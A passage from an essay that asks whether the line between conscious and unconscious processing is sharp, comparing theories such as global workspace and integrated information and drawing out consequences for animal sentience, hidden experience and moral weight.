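Higher-order theories explain the typists well. When a typist corrects an error and sincerely denies making it, information about the error guided their fingers, but they did not represent themselves as having that information. The people who steered a deviated cursor are a harder case for the sparse versions. When they wrongly denied a deviation, they were less confident than when there had been none, so their brains were tracking, to some extent, how reliable their information was. If such tracking makes a perception conscious,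 they may have been conscious of the deviations they denied. A sparse theorist could answer that their brains tracked the reliability of their answer rather than the reliability of the signal from the cursor, but the theory needs a principled way to separate the two.

Fleming also notes that researchers have changed people's confidence without changing their performance, by stimulating the prefrontal cortex or training its activity. This supports the idea that the brain monitors perception separately, but it does not show that people's experience changed along with their confidence.

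In simulations of Fleming's model, something like ignition appears without any workspace. A clear stimulus produces a strong mismatch with what the brain expected, and this mismatch spreads through the layers. Recordings of a sudden jump in brain activity may therefore be compatible with either Fleming's model or workspace theory.

### Feedback within the sensory areas

Lamme's recurrent processing theory began with observations about timing. In about the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, which pick out features such as colour, shape and motion. By about 200 milliseconds, the sweep may reach frontal areas that prepare actions. Around the same time, higher visual areas start sending signals back to lower ones. If this exchange grows to include frontal areas, the person can attend to the picture, remember it and report it.

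Lamme argues that the forward sweep is unconscious however far it travels, because experimenters find it even in anaesthetised animals. He holds that two-way exchange within the visual areas is enough for experience, and that the wider exchange adds only the ability to know and report what one is experiencing.

In a 2017 experiment, Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues showed people notched circles that create the illusion of a shape, and compared the effects of masking and the attentional blink. Masking disrupted the pattern of brain activity that marked the illusory shape, but the attentional blink did not. Lamme takes this to show that the brain can organise visual input without attention. If such organisation is enough for experience, people see words during the attentional blink that they report missing. The all-or-none ratings that Sergent and Dehaene present as evidence for a sharp divide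 would then reflect a jump in access, not in experience.

The ratings alone cannot refute this interpretation, and the experiment does not establish it. If someone misses the word, Dehaene would call their state preconscious, and a higher-order theorist would call it unconscious. Lamme admits that the dispute becomes "almost a matter of taste" when each side uses its own criterion. He proposes judging theories by what they explain about vision, such as how people see a face as one thing with a shape, a colour and an expression. That may be a good test of a theory of vision, but it helps to judge theories of consciousness only if unconscious processing cannot achieve the same unity.

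On Lamme's theory, experience would probably come in degrees. Feedback is distinct from forward signaling, but it can be weak or strong, brief or lasting, and can involve a few areas or many. Lamme does not specify exactly how much feedback is enough for experience. The person who had only a vague sense of their foot might have had weak feedback about it, and the theory would need no special rule for that case.

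### A quantity with a border

Supporters of integrated information theory start from experience, which they hold is always unified, specific and definite, and infer that whatever produces it must be too. They measure how much a system in its current state influences itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and call this integrated information, or phi. In their view, the system with the most phi is conscious, and neurons outside it do not contribute directly to its experience.

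On this theory, consciousness comes in degrees because phi can be higher or lower. But the conscious system always has an exact border, so each neuron either belongs to it or does not. A damage signal outside the border would contribute nothing to experience, and a half-conscious pain would be impossible. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues publish a table in which the theory's supporters list findings that would challenge it, including evidence that the conscious part of the brain lacks a definite border.

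The exact border in integrated information theory has the odd consequence that if two overlapping systems have almost the same phi, only the one with slightly more is conscious. A tiny change in a few connections could reverse which one that is. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel agrees that the theory requires sharp lines and thinks this leads to conclusions few people would accept.

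The six cases hardly affect integrated information theory, because they show how people behave and what they report, and the theory defines consciousness by neither. Critics object to this independence from behaviour. They point out that for any network with feedback, engineers could in principle build a network without feedback that gives the same outputs. It would produce the same reports about experience, yet the theory assigns it a different amount of consciousness. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude that such a theory is either false or impossible to tell from its opposite by any behavioural experiment. They also note replies to this argument, including the objection that it relies too heavily on behaviour.

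### No inner border to explain

Dennett and Blackmore call themselves illusionists. They accept that people see sunlight and feel pain, and Blackmore objects strongly to critics who say illusionists deny this. But they deny that conscious states have an extra inner property that unconscious ones lack. An illusionist therefore has no border to find in the tack example, and must instead explain why people feel sure there is one.

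Attention schema theory may explain why people find a half-conscious pain impossible to imagine. The theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and uses it to conclude that it is aware of whatever it is attending to. This model might represent awareness as either present or absent, even if attention itself varied smoothly, and so have no way to represent a half-conscious pain. Schwitzgebel similarly suggests that introspection and memory may make experiences seem more definite than they were.

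The six cases fit illusionism easily. An illusionist expects a content to have some of its effects without others, as when a typist's fingers register an error that the typist denies. But the cases give illusionism only limited support, because it does not predict which effects will occur separately or when. A sudden ignition would not refute illusionism either, since a content could happen to acquire all its effects at nearly the same time.

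### What "unseen" trials may contain

Much of the evidence for these theories comes from the contrast method, which gives misleading results if the "unseen" trials contain weak experiences. The two observers described earlier were equally sensitive, but the neutral one reported 69% of the flashes and the cautious one only 31%. If experience begins at the level of evidence where the neutral observer starts to say "yes", then the cautious observer experienced about 38 of every 100 flashes without reporting them. These make up 55% of that observer's 69 "unseen" trials.

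Suppose that activity in the visual areas accompanies every experience, however weak, and that widespread activity occurs only when the person is sure enough to say "yes". The researcher will find both kinds of activity on every "seen" trial. On the "unseen" trials, widespread activity will never appear, but activity in the visual areas will appear more than half the time. Widespread activity will therefore look like the better mark of consciousness, although in this example it marks only a confident "yes".

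An error of this kind favours global workspace theory over recurrent processing theory. It could explain why Roelfsema's team found strong activity in the monkeys' visual areas whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Dehaene concludes that these areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception, because their activity did not distinguish reported dots from unreported ones. His conclusion follows only if the monkeys had no experience of the dots they failed to report.

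Trials also differ in what happens before and after the experience. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, people may see a stimulus on one trial and miss it on another because their alertness, attention or expectations differed. After seeing it, they plan and make a report. Comparing seen and unseen trials mixes all of these differences with whatever makes the perception conscious.

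### Experiments without reports

Researchers try to remove the effects of reporting by not asking for reports. They often use binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person's perception switches between the two. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* explains that subtracting brain activity recorded without reports from activity recorded with them shows what reporting adds. The remaining activity should be closer to the activity that accompanies the experience.

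In a 2014 study of rivalry by Stefan Frässle and colleagues, activity in the frontal lobes followed people's introspection and reporting, not the switches in what they saw. Lamme cites experiments suggesting that the P3, the late electrical response, also has more to do with the task and the report than with experience. This weakens one piece of evidence for a sharp divide, the all-or-none pattern of the P3 in the attentional blink, because that pattern may arise from people having to decide what to report.

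Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues conclude in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that when participants do not have to report what they see, prefrontal activity drops greatly while sensory activity stays largely unchanged. Most of the studies still find that some part of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, responds to what people consciously see. They take these results as evidence against both the claim that consciousness needs brain-wide activity and the claim that sensory areas are enough.

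Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige mention a study that found a bifurcation, in which brain activity splits into two distinct courses, whether or not people had to give a report. This is better evidence for a sharp divide than the P3, because the need to choose an answer cannot explain it. They also point out that in any experiment without a report, the researcher does not know what the person experienced. Removing the key press does not stop people from silently judging what they see, so some of the remaining frontal activity may come from those judgements.

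### The Cogitate test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of the two theories. The test avoided comparing seen with unseen stimuli. It was run by the Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, working with leading supporters of both. The two sides agreed in advance on predictions, methods and what would count as failure. The consortium then recorded brain activity from 256 people, using functional MRI for 120, magnetic recordings for 102, and electrodes already implanted in the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy.

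Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. They pressed a button for a few targets, such as a particular face. Many pictures belonged to categories irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could study conscious perception with little influence from reporting.

Supporters of global workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it vanished, because the person's experience changes both times. In between, the brain would store the picture without sustained activity. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the picture was shown.

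| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal activity reveals what the person sees | It revealed the kind of picture (a face or an object), with about 70% accuracy in the electrode recordings, but not which individual face or object. It revealed which way a face was turned only weakly, in the magnetic recordings |
| The prefrontal cortex ignites at the start and end of a picture | Many electrodes responded at the start, but in the main analysis none of 655 showed the predicted response at both |
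| Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture | It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, and information about the kind of picture also lasted, but information about which way a face was turned did not |
| Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised | They did not |

The researchers found responses in visual areas when a picture disappeared, so their methods could detect such responses. The missing response in the prefrontal cortex is therefore a serious problem for the workspace theory. A defender might say that people paid no attention to the blank screen, so it never entered the workspace. But the theory would then imply that they were not conscious that the picture had gone, which an experimenter could test by asking them.

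The test also shows that ignition and experience match only loosely in time, even on the theory's own terms. People see a picture for as long as they look at it, while ignition should last a fraction of a second. The theory's supporters hold that experience can continue between updates of the workspace while the brain stores the content silently. Yet Dehaene also holds that information stored only in the strength of connections between neurons is unconscious. He therefore needs something that distinguishes silent storage during an experience from silent storage in general, and ignition does not, because it is over by then.

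The result for integrated information theory is less clear than it looks. The main measure did not show the synchrony the theory predicted, but only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, where much of that synchrony was expected. Supporters of either theory can also keep its mathematical core and change their claims about where in the brain it applies.

The test used clearly visible pictures, so weak signals cannot explain the missing responses. But because nobody was near the threshold of seeing, the test is limited as evidence about a sharp divide. It shows that, contrary to prediction, ignition does not accompany every change in experience, but it leaves open whether ignition is all-or-none when a person barely sees something.

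Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also conclude that an experiment on the cortical activity that accompanies access tests many theories at once and rarely favours one of them. Of the ten theories they examined of how particular contents become conscious, six make an explicit prediction about this activity and three more imply one. Ferrante and colleagues named the lack of single-neuron recordings as a limitation of their study and expected animal experiments to help. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

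### Several properties instead of one divide

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also argue that researchers fail to distinguish seven things: unconscious processing, conscious content, access, the brain's representation of its own processing as it happens, control of action, reconstruction after the event, and whatever has the experiences. They hold that these vary separately and are not degrees of one thing.

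The proposal describes some of the cases better than "conscious" or "unconscious" does. A typist who deletes a letter and denies making an error has control without representing what they are doing. A speaker who reports saying "green" after hearing it through headphones is reconstructing what they said. But the proposal still lists conscious content, and it remains open whether Blackmore's glance at her watch was part of hers, and whether that question has an answer. The proposal separates the conscious/unconscious divide from several others that people confuse with it, but does not remove it.

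Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues treat phenomenal consciousness and access as two conditions that a state must meet to be conscious, whereas Block treats them as two types of consciousness. The brain must organise the information in a form that could be felt, and the information must be able to influence the rest of the system at least slightly. On this view, the hiss that people noticed only when it stopped was unconscious until then, and the states that Lamme thinks people experience without access are also unconscious.

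This definition restores a single line, but the line is not sharp, because organisation and influence both come in degrees and "at least slightly" has no exact meaning. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues raise the possibility that a sharp boundary could still arise. Organisation might attract attention, which would improve the organisation, which would attract more attention. They compare this to the channels in a neuron's membrane, which open as the voltage rises and make it rise further, so that the neuron fires in an all-or-none way. Similarly, the two conditions could reinforce each other until a state met both almost at once.

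Other researchers doubt that all conscious states share one mechanism. *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness* argues that even within vision, the location, timing and direction of the activity linked to awareness vary with the circumstances. If so, words might become conscious abruptly and colours gradually, and each group of experimenters could be right about the stimuli it used. Dylan Ludwig argues in *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* that a general theory has to identify features that are present only when consciousness is, because researchers use those features to separate conscious from unconscious cases. If each kind of experience has its own mechanism, there may be no such feature, and so no single boundary between conscious and unconscious processing for a theory to identify.

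### What would decide between them

The theories would not suffer equally if the divide turned out to be blurred.

| Theory | If consciousness comes in degrees | If some states are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Refutes the claim that consciousness always begins with a jump, but the theory could say that wider broadcast means more consciousness | Supporters would have to accept partial ignition |
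| Higher-order | Sparse versions need little change, and rich versions need degrees of self-representation | Supporters would have to accept borderline cases of self-representation |
| Recurrent processing | More feedback could mean more consciousness | Supporters would have to accept that some amounts of feedback are borderline |
| Integrated information | The theory already includes degrees | Refutes the theory, because the conscious system must have a definite border |
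| Illusionism | What its supporters expect | What its supporters expect |

Only two theories are at serious risk, each from a different result. A global workspace theorist who gave up the jump would be left with something very close to Dennett's view that consciousness is influence in the brain. A supporter of integrated information theory could not give up the border so easily, because it follows from one of the theory's starting points, that every experience is definite.

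To support the sharp-divide view, an experiment would need to find several measures changing together. Researchers could show words, colours and sounds at many closely spaced strengths and record brain activity without asking for reports on most trials. On the rest, they could collect four-step visibility ratings and measure confidence, discrimination and later memory. A sharp divide would gain strong support if brain activity split into two groups on the trials without reports, if people rarely used the middle visibility ratings, and if confidence and memory improved at the same point for every kind of stimulus. If instead each measure rose at its own rate, or the jump appeared for words but not for colours, the result would favour a graded view or several separate mechanisms.

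Even given the first result, Lamme could still say that access had jumped and experience had not. The result might also be true of human brains but not of consciousness in general. Schwitzgebel compares the human workspace to a basketball hoop, because it is usually clear whether the ball has gone through. But he thinks that a differently built system, such as a future AI that shares information only among some of its parts, might often half-ignite.

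## What follows for animals and for brain systems that cannot report

When someone touches a hot stove, a circuit through the spinal cord pulls the hand away without a signal from the brain. Some comatose patients also pull back a leg when a doctor pinches it. So if a fish or a crab pulls away from something harmful, the movement alone is poor evidence that the animal feels pain.

Many researchers extend this reasoning to other behaviour, arguing that if people can do something unconsciously, an animal's doing it is weak evidence that the animal is conscious. Suppose that 90% of conscious animals and 30% of unconscious ones would show some behaviour. Someone who thought an animal had a 50% chance of being conscious should raise that to 75% on seeing the behaviour. If studies of people convince them that 80% of unconscious animals would show it too, they should raise it only to about 53%.

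### Checking 53 features

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies animal welfare among other causes, listed 53 features that might indicate a capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience and looked for them in 12 groups of animals as part of a project on invertebrates. For the same project, Waldhorn (2019) asked in *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?* which of these features people can show unconsciously. The table gives some of the answers.

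| Feature | Evidence from people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling away from harm | The reflex can survive in a coma | Among the weakest evidence of consciousness |
| Avoiding a taste after a bad experience with it | People can acquire the aversion unconsciously | Among the weakest |
| Finding one's way and using tools | Sleepwalkers sometimes do both | Can happen unconsciously, but only in rare cases |
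| Learning from context | Researchers dispute whether people do this unconsciously | Seems conscious, with some doubt |
| Fighting back | People usually do it deliberately, though strong emotion might trigger it | Probably conscious |

The weakest group also includes almost all other reactions to harm and simple forms of learning such as habituation, in which an animal responds less to a repeated stimulus. Elsewhere in the project, Rethink Priorities concluded that more complex reactions, such as protecting an injury over a long period, might be evidence about experience.

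Waldhorn warns that a process that is sometimes unconscious in people may usually be conscious, and may be conscious in other species even if it is not in ours. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, adds that different animals may do the same thing by different means. But he also thinks that people who infer consciousness from such features usually compare too few systems. The nerves of the human gut and short computer programs have some of the features, and slime moulds, which have no neurons, can solve mazes. Most people think that none of these is conscious.

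### What "unconsciously" meant in the human studies

Waldhorn classed a function as unconscious if people might not have intended it and might not report it. For the reactions to harm and the simple kinds of learning, the evidence clearly met only the first condition. Waldhorn guesses that people could report these functions under the best conditions. Someone whose hand jerks back from a stove, for example, usually feels it jerk. The human evidence mainly shows that these functions are automatic, which does not make them unconscious.

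Other studies rely on the absence of a report. In one that Waldhorn describes, experimenters flashed the name of a brand of iced tea for a few thousandths of a second, and thirsty people who had been shown it then preferred that brand. If some of them faintly saw the name but were cautious about saying so, the study shows only that a faint experience can influence a choice. Waldhorn also notes that several well-known findings about such influences have failed to replicate.

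If "unconsciously" means only "without report", the inference shows only that a behaviour does not depend on being able to report it. We already knew this from animals, which perform the behaviour and cannot report anything. Muehlhauser makes a related point about ranking features as evidence of consciousness in animals. Something people seem to do only consciously looks like better evidence than something they seem to do unconsciously at times, but both may always be conscious if people have experiences they cannot detect by introspection.

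Drawing conclusions about animals from people raises another problem. A driver who remembers nothing of the last few miles learned to drive while paying attention, and a sleepwalker who uses a tool learned to use it while awake. These cases show that a normally conscious creature can sometimes use a skill without consciousness, but they don't show that a creature that was never conscious could acquire it. This objection is weaker for habituation, which takes no deliberate practice.

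The inference still works for the simplest reactions. Muehlhauser cites patients who stay awake during hand surgery after an anaesthetic has blocked the nerves in the arm. Their pain receptors fire intensely, but they watch the operation and feel nothing. A cautious criterion is unlikely to explain this, because a patient who felt a scalpel would have every reason to say so. Activity in pain receptors is therefore weak evidence of pain in any animal. For abilities that people show only with faint stimuli or during lapses of memory, the human studies support only the conclusion that an animal might do the same thing with weak experience or with none.

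One version of the inference relies on anatomy instead of behaviour. James Rose and others argue that people are conscious only of activity in certain parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Fish have no neocortex, the largest part of the human cortex, so by this argument they probably feel nothing. But much of the evidence that activity elsewhere is unconscious comes from people being unable to report it, and speech itself depends heavily on the cortex. Muehlhauser accepts that unreportable experience, if it exists, would weaken the argument.

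### Experiences that nobody can report

As a teenager, Muehlhauser sometimes twisted an ankle playing basketball but noticed only when the play ended, perhaps five seconds later, and he felt a rush of pain. He assumes he felt no pain during those five seconds, but he thinks some part of his brain may have felt the injury before "he" did. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", and those a person cannot detect by introspection "hidden qualia".

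Kastrup (2017), in *There Is an 'Unconscious,' but It May Well Be Conscious*, argues that all mental processes may be felt. One reason people fail to report some of them, he argues, is that reporting an experience requires knowing that one has it. In most dreams, for example, people have experiences without reflecting that they are having them. He suggests that blindsight patients likewise see moving objects consciously but do not know that they do.

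The other reason is dissociation, in which an experience is cut off from the part of the mind that reports. Kastrup's main example is dissociative identity disorder, in which one person seems to have several personalities, or alters. In the case of "Miss Beauchamp", studied by Morton Prince, an alter called Sally said she knew at the time what Miss Beauchamp was thinking and doing. But Sally could say this only once she was able to speak, so she was reporting on the past, and people's sense of what they were conscious of a moment ago is uncertain even in ordinary cases.

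A German woman had some alters who said they were blind and others who could see. The brain activity that normally accompanies sight was missing when a blind alter was in control and returned with a sighted one. Kastrup takes this as a sign of how powerful dissociation is, but it isn't evidence that the blind alters had visual experiences they couldn't report, because the visual processing that might have been experienced was missing too. He acknowledges that nobody can currently confirm or rule out several streams of experience running side by side. Dreams show that people can have experiences without reflecting on them, but it doesn't follow that every process people fail to report is an experience.

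Muehlhauser's other cases include a patient known as GK, who could identify an object on either side but denied seeing the left one when there was an object on each side. When the left object was a face, a brain area that responds to faces was almost as active as when GK reported seeing a face. Block suggests that GK may have experienced the face without knowing it. Alternatively, that area may be only part of what produces the experience, or the experience may need some further activity that was missing. All of these explanations predict that GK would deny seeing the face.

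Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga, who studied these split-brain patients, first thought that each half had its own stream of consciousness. He rejected the idea in 1992, but by 2016 he thought there was ample evidence for it. Three patients learned to speak a little using the right half, but Muehlhauser knows of no detailed description of experience from both halves of one brain. In a different operation, surgeons disconnect one half entirely and leave it in the skull. Patients recover and live ordinary lives with the other half. If the disconnected half feels anything, it has no way to show it.

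Even if a split brain has two streams of consciousness, that would not show that small parts of a healthy brain have experiences. Half a human brain is still very complex, and the surgery may have created the second stream.

Derek Shiller offers two general arguments. The first is that our senses miss a great deal, such as ultraviolet light and very high sounds, because detecting everything would take more resources than it is worth, and introspection probably misses a lot too. This is a good reason to expect unnoticed processes, but it leaves open whether any of them are felt. Shiller also lists five possible kinds of hidden experience and argues that at least one probably exists. If each kind had a 10% chance and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But they are probably not independent, because if experience requires access, none of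 the five can exist.

Introspection cannot, by definition, detect hidden experiences. Brain recordings do not help without a theory of which activity is felt, and researchers test such theories mainly against reports. Muehlhauser thinks that a sufficiently convincing theory could supply strong evidence, but that no current theory explains enough to do so.

### Counting conscious subsystems

If parts of a brain have experiences of their own, a larger brain may contain more of them, and this could affect how much weight to give people compared with animals. The argument has two premises:

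1. Some parts of the brain would be conscious if they worked alone.
2. A part that would be conscious alone is also conscious as part of a larger brain.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If there were one conscious subject for every 220 million neurons, a person would contain about 400 subjects and a chicken one. Someone who gave each of the two premises only a 20% chance would still expect about 17 subjects per person (0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1). They might conclude that relieving a person's pain does about 17 times as much good as relieving a chicken's.

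The organisation that compiled the 53 features later assessed this idea and recommended not acting on it for now. One reason is that theories of consciousness mostly rest on matching brain activity to people's reports, so finding the same kind of activity in a part that cannot report does not show that the part is conscious. Another is that a patch of human brain with as many neurons as a fly's brain evolved to serve the rest of the brain rather than to control a whole animal, so it probably lacks the links to senses, behaviour and other mental states that many theories require.

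The assessment also found that the idea would have surprising practical results, because theories that imply small parts of the brain are conscious tend to imply that mites and ants are too. Someone who acted on these theories consistently might end up spending far more on invertebrates rather than on people. The probabilities are low and likely to change a lot with each new argument, and no foreseeable evidence would settle them.

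If theories based on human reports were uninformative about anything that cannot report, they would be uninformative about chickens, which cannot report either. The reply is that we have separate reasons to think chickens are conscious, such as their behaviour and their evolutionary relationship to us, and no such reasons for a patch of cortex. But people can apparently show some of the same kinds of behaviour unconsciously.

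### Moral weight for a stretch of processing

In his Reducing Suffering essay about the tack, Tomasik compares several ways of assigning moral weight to the steps between the injury and the shout. All the weight could go to one moment, or every moment in a longer stretch could count equally. The weight could also rise gradually, peak as the damage signal spreads through the brain, and then fall gradually. If every step had equal weight, the tack's breaking the skin would matter as much as the brain's response, and he expects few people to accept that.

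Tomasik favours something like the curve, because he finds no sharp break between the steps. He also argues that caring about pain consists of many responses in the brain and body, so people care about the whole process. He concedes that this may be too literal, since a parent cares about a child's welfare, not the parent's own brain responses.

If the curve never falls to zero, nerve signals in the foot matter a little even when an anaesthetic stops them from reaching the brain. If they counted for a millionth as much as the pain they would normally cause, a million operations under local anaesthetic would be as bad as one without it. Tomasik takes this possibility seriously but does not insist on it, because the signals may matter only because of their connections to the rest of the brain.

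This conclusion does not follow from gradual change, because signals in the foot could count for nothing and the first steps in the brain for very little. There would then be an exact starting point, but its location would hardly matter.

On the opposing view, only definite experience matters morally. Muehlhauser is not sure he cares about a fish's injury if it involves no more than what he underwent in the five seconds before his ankle hurt. Another essay on Reducing Suffering quotes Dennett on the signals that stop sleepers from lying in positions that would damage their joints. Dennett held that such states matter only if they cause suffering to an enduring subject. Tomasik replies that being a subject also comes in degrees. People absorbed in a task may lose track of themselves entirely, and few would say that their experiences then don't count.

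Both sides face difficulties if, as Schwitzgebel argues, some states are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Someone unsure whether a fish feels pain can weight its pain by the probability that it exists, but if there is no fact about whether it does, there is no such probability to estimate. Muehlhauser expects the boundary to be fuzzy but still gave probabilities in 2017, which he called "made-up". He judged that fish were more likely than not to be conscious and that insects were unlikely to be.

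People who count only definite experience would have to ignore borderline pain completely and accept that a tiny change in the brain could make it start to matter. They could give borderline pain partial weight instead, but that would concede much of Tomasik's point. Tomasik would have to accept that nothing in the brain determines how much weight simpler processes should get. Signals in a foot might count for a millionth of a pain or a trillionth, and when policies affect enormous numbers of very simple animals, the choice of weight could decide which policy is best.

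Muehlhauser illustrates the problem with two imaginary peoples, one that holds water sacred and one that holds life sacred. When chemists discover that water is H₂O, the water-lovers easily transfer their concern to H₂O. Biologists then find that life consists of many processes that vary from one organism to another. Some life-lovers decide to value anything carbon-based that grows and reproduces, which includes certain crystals. Others require that a living thing reproduce without help, which excludes a species of wasp. Muehlhauser expects consciousness to turn out more like life than like water, and he expects even people who start with similar values to disagree about which brain processes matter as a result.
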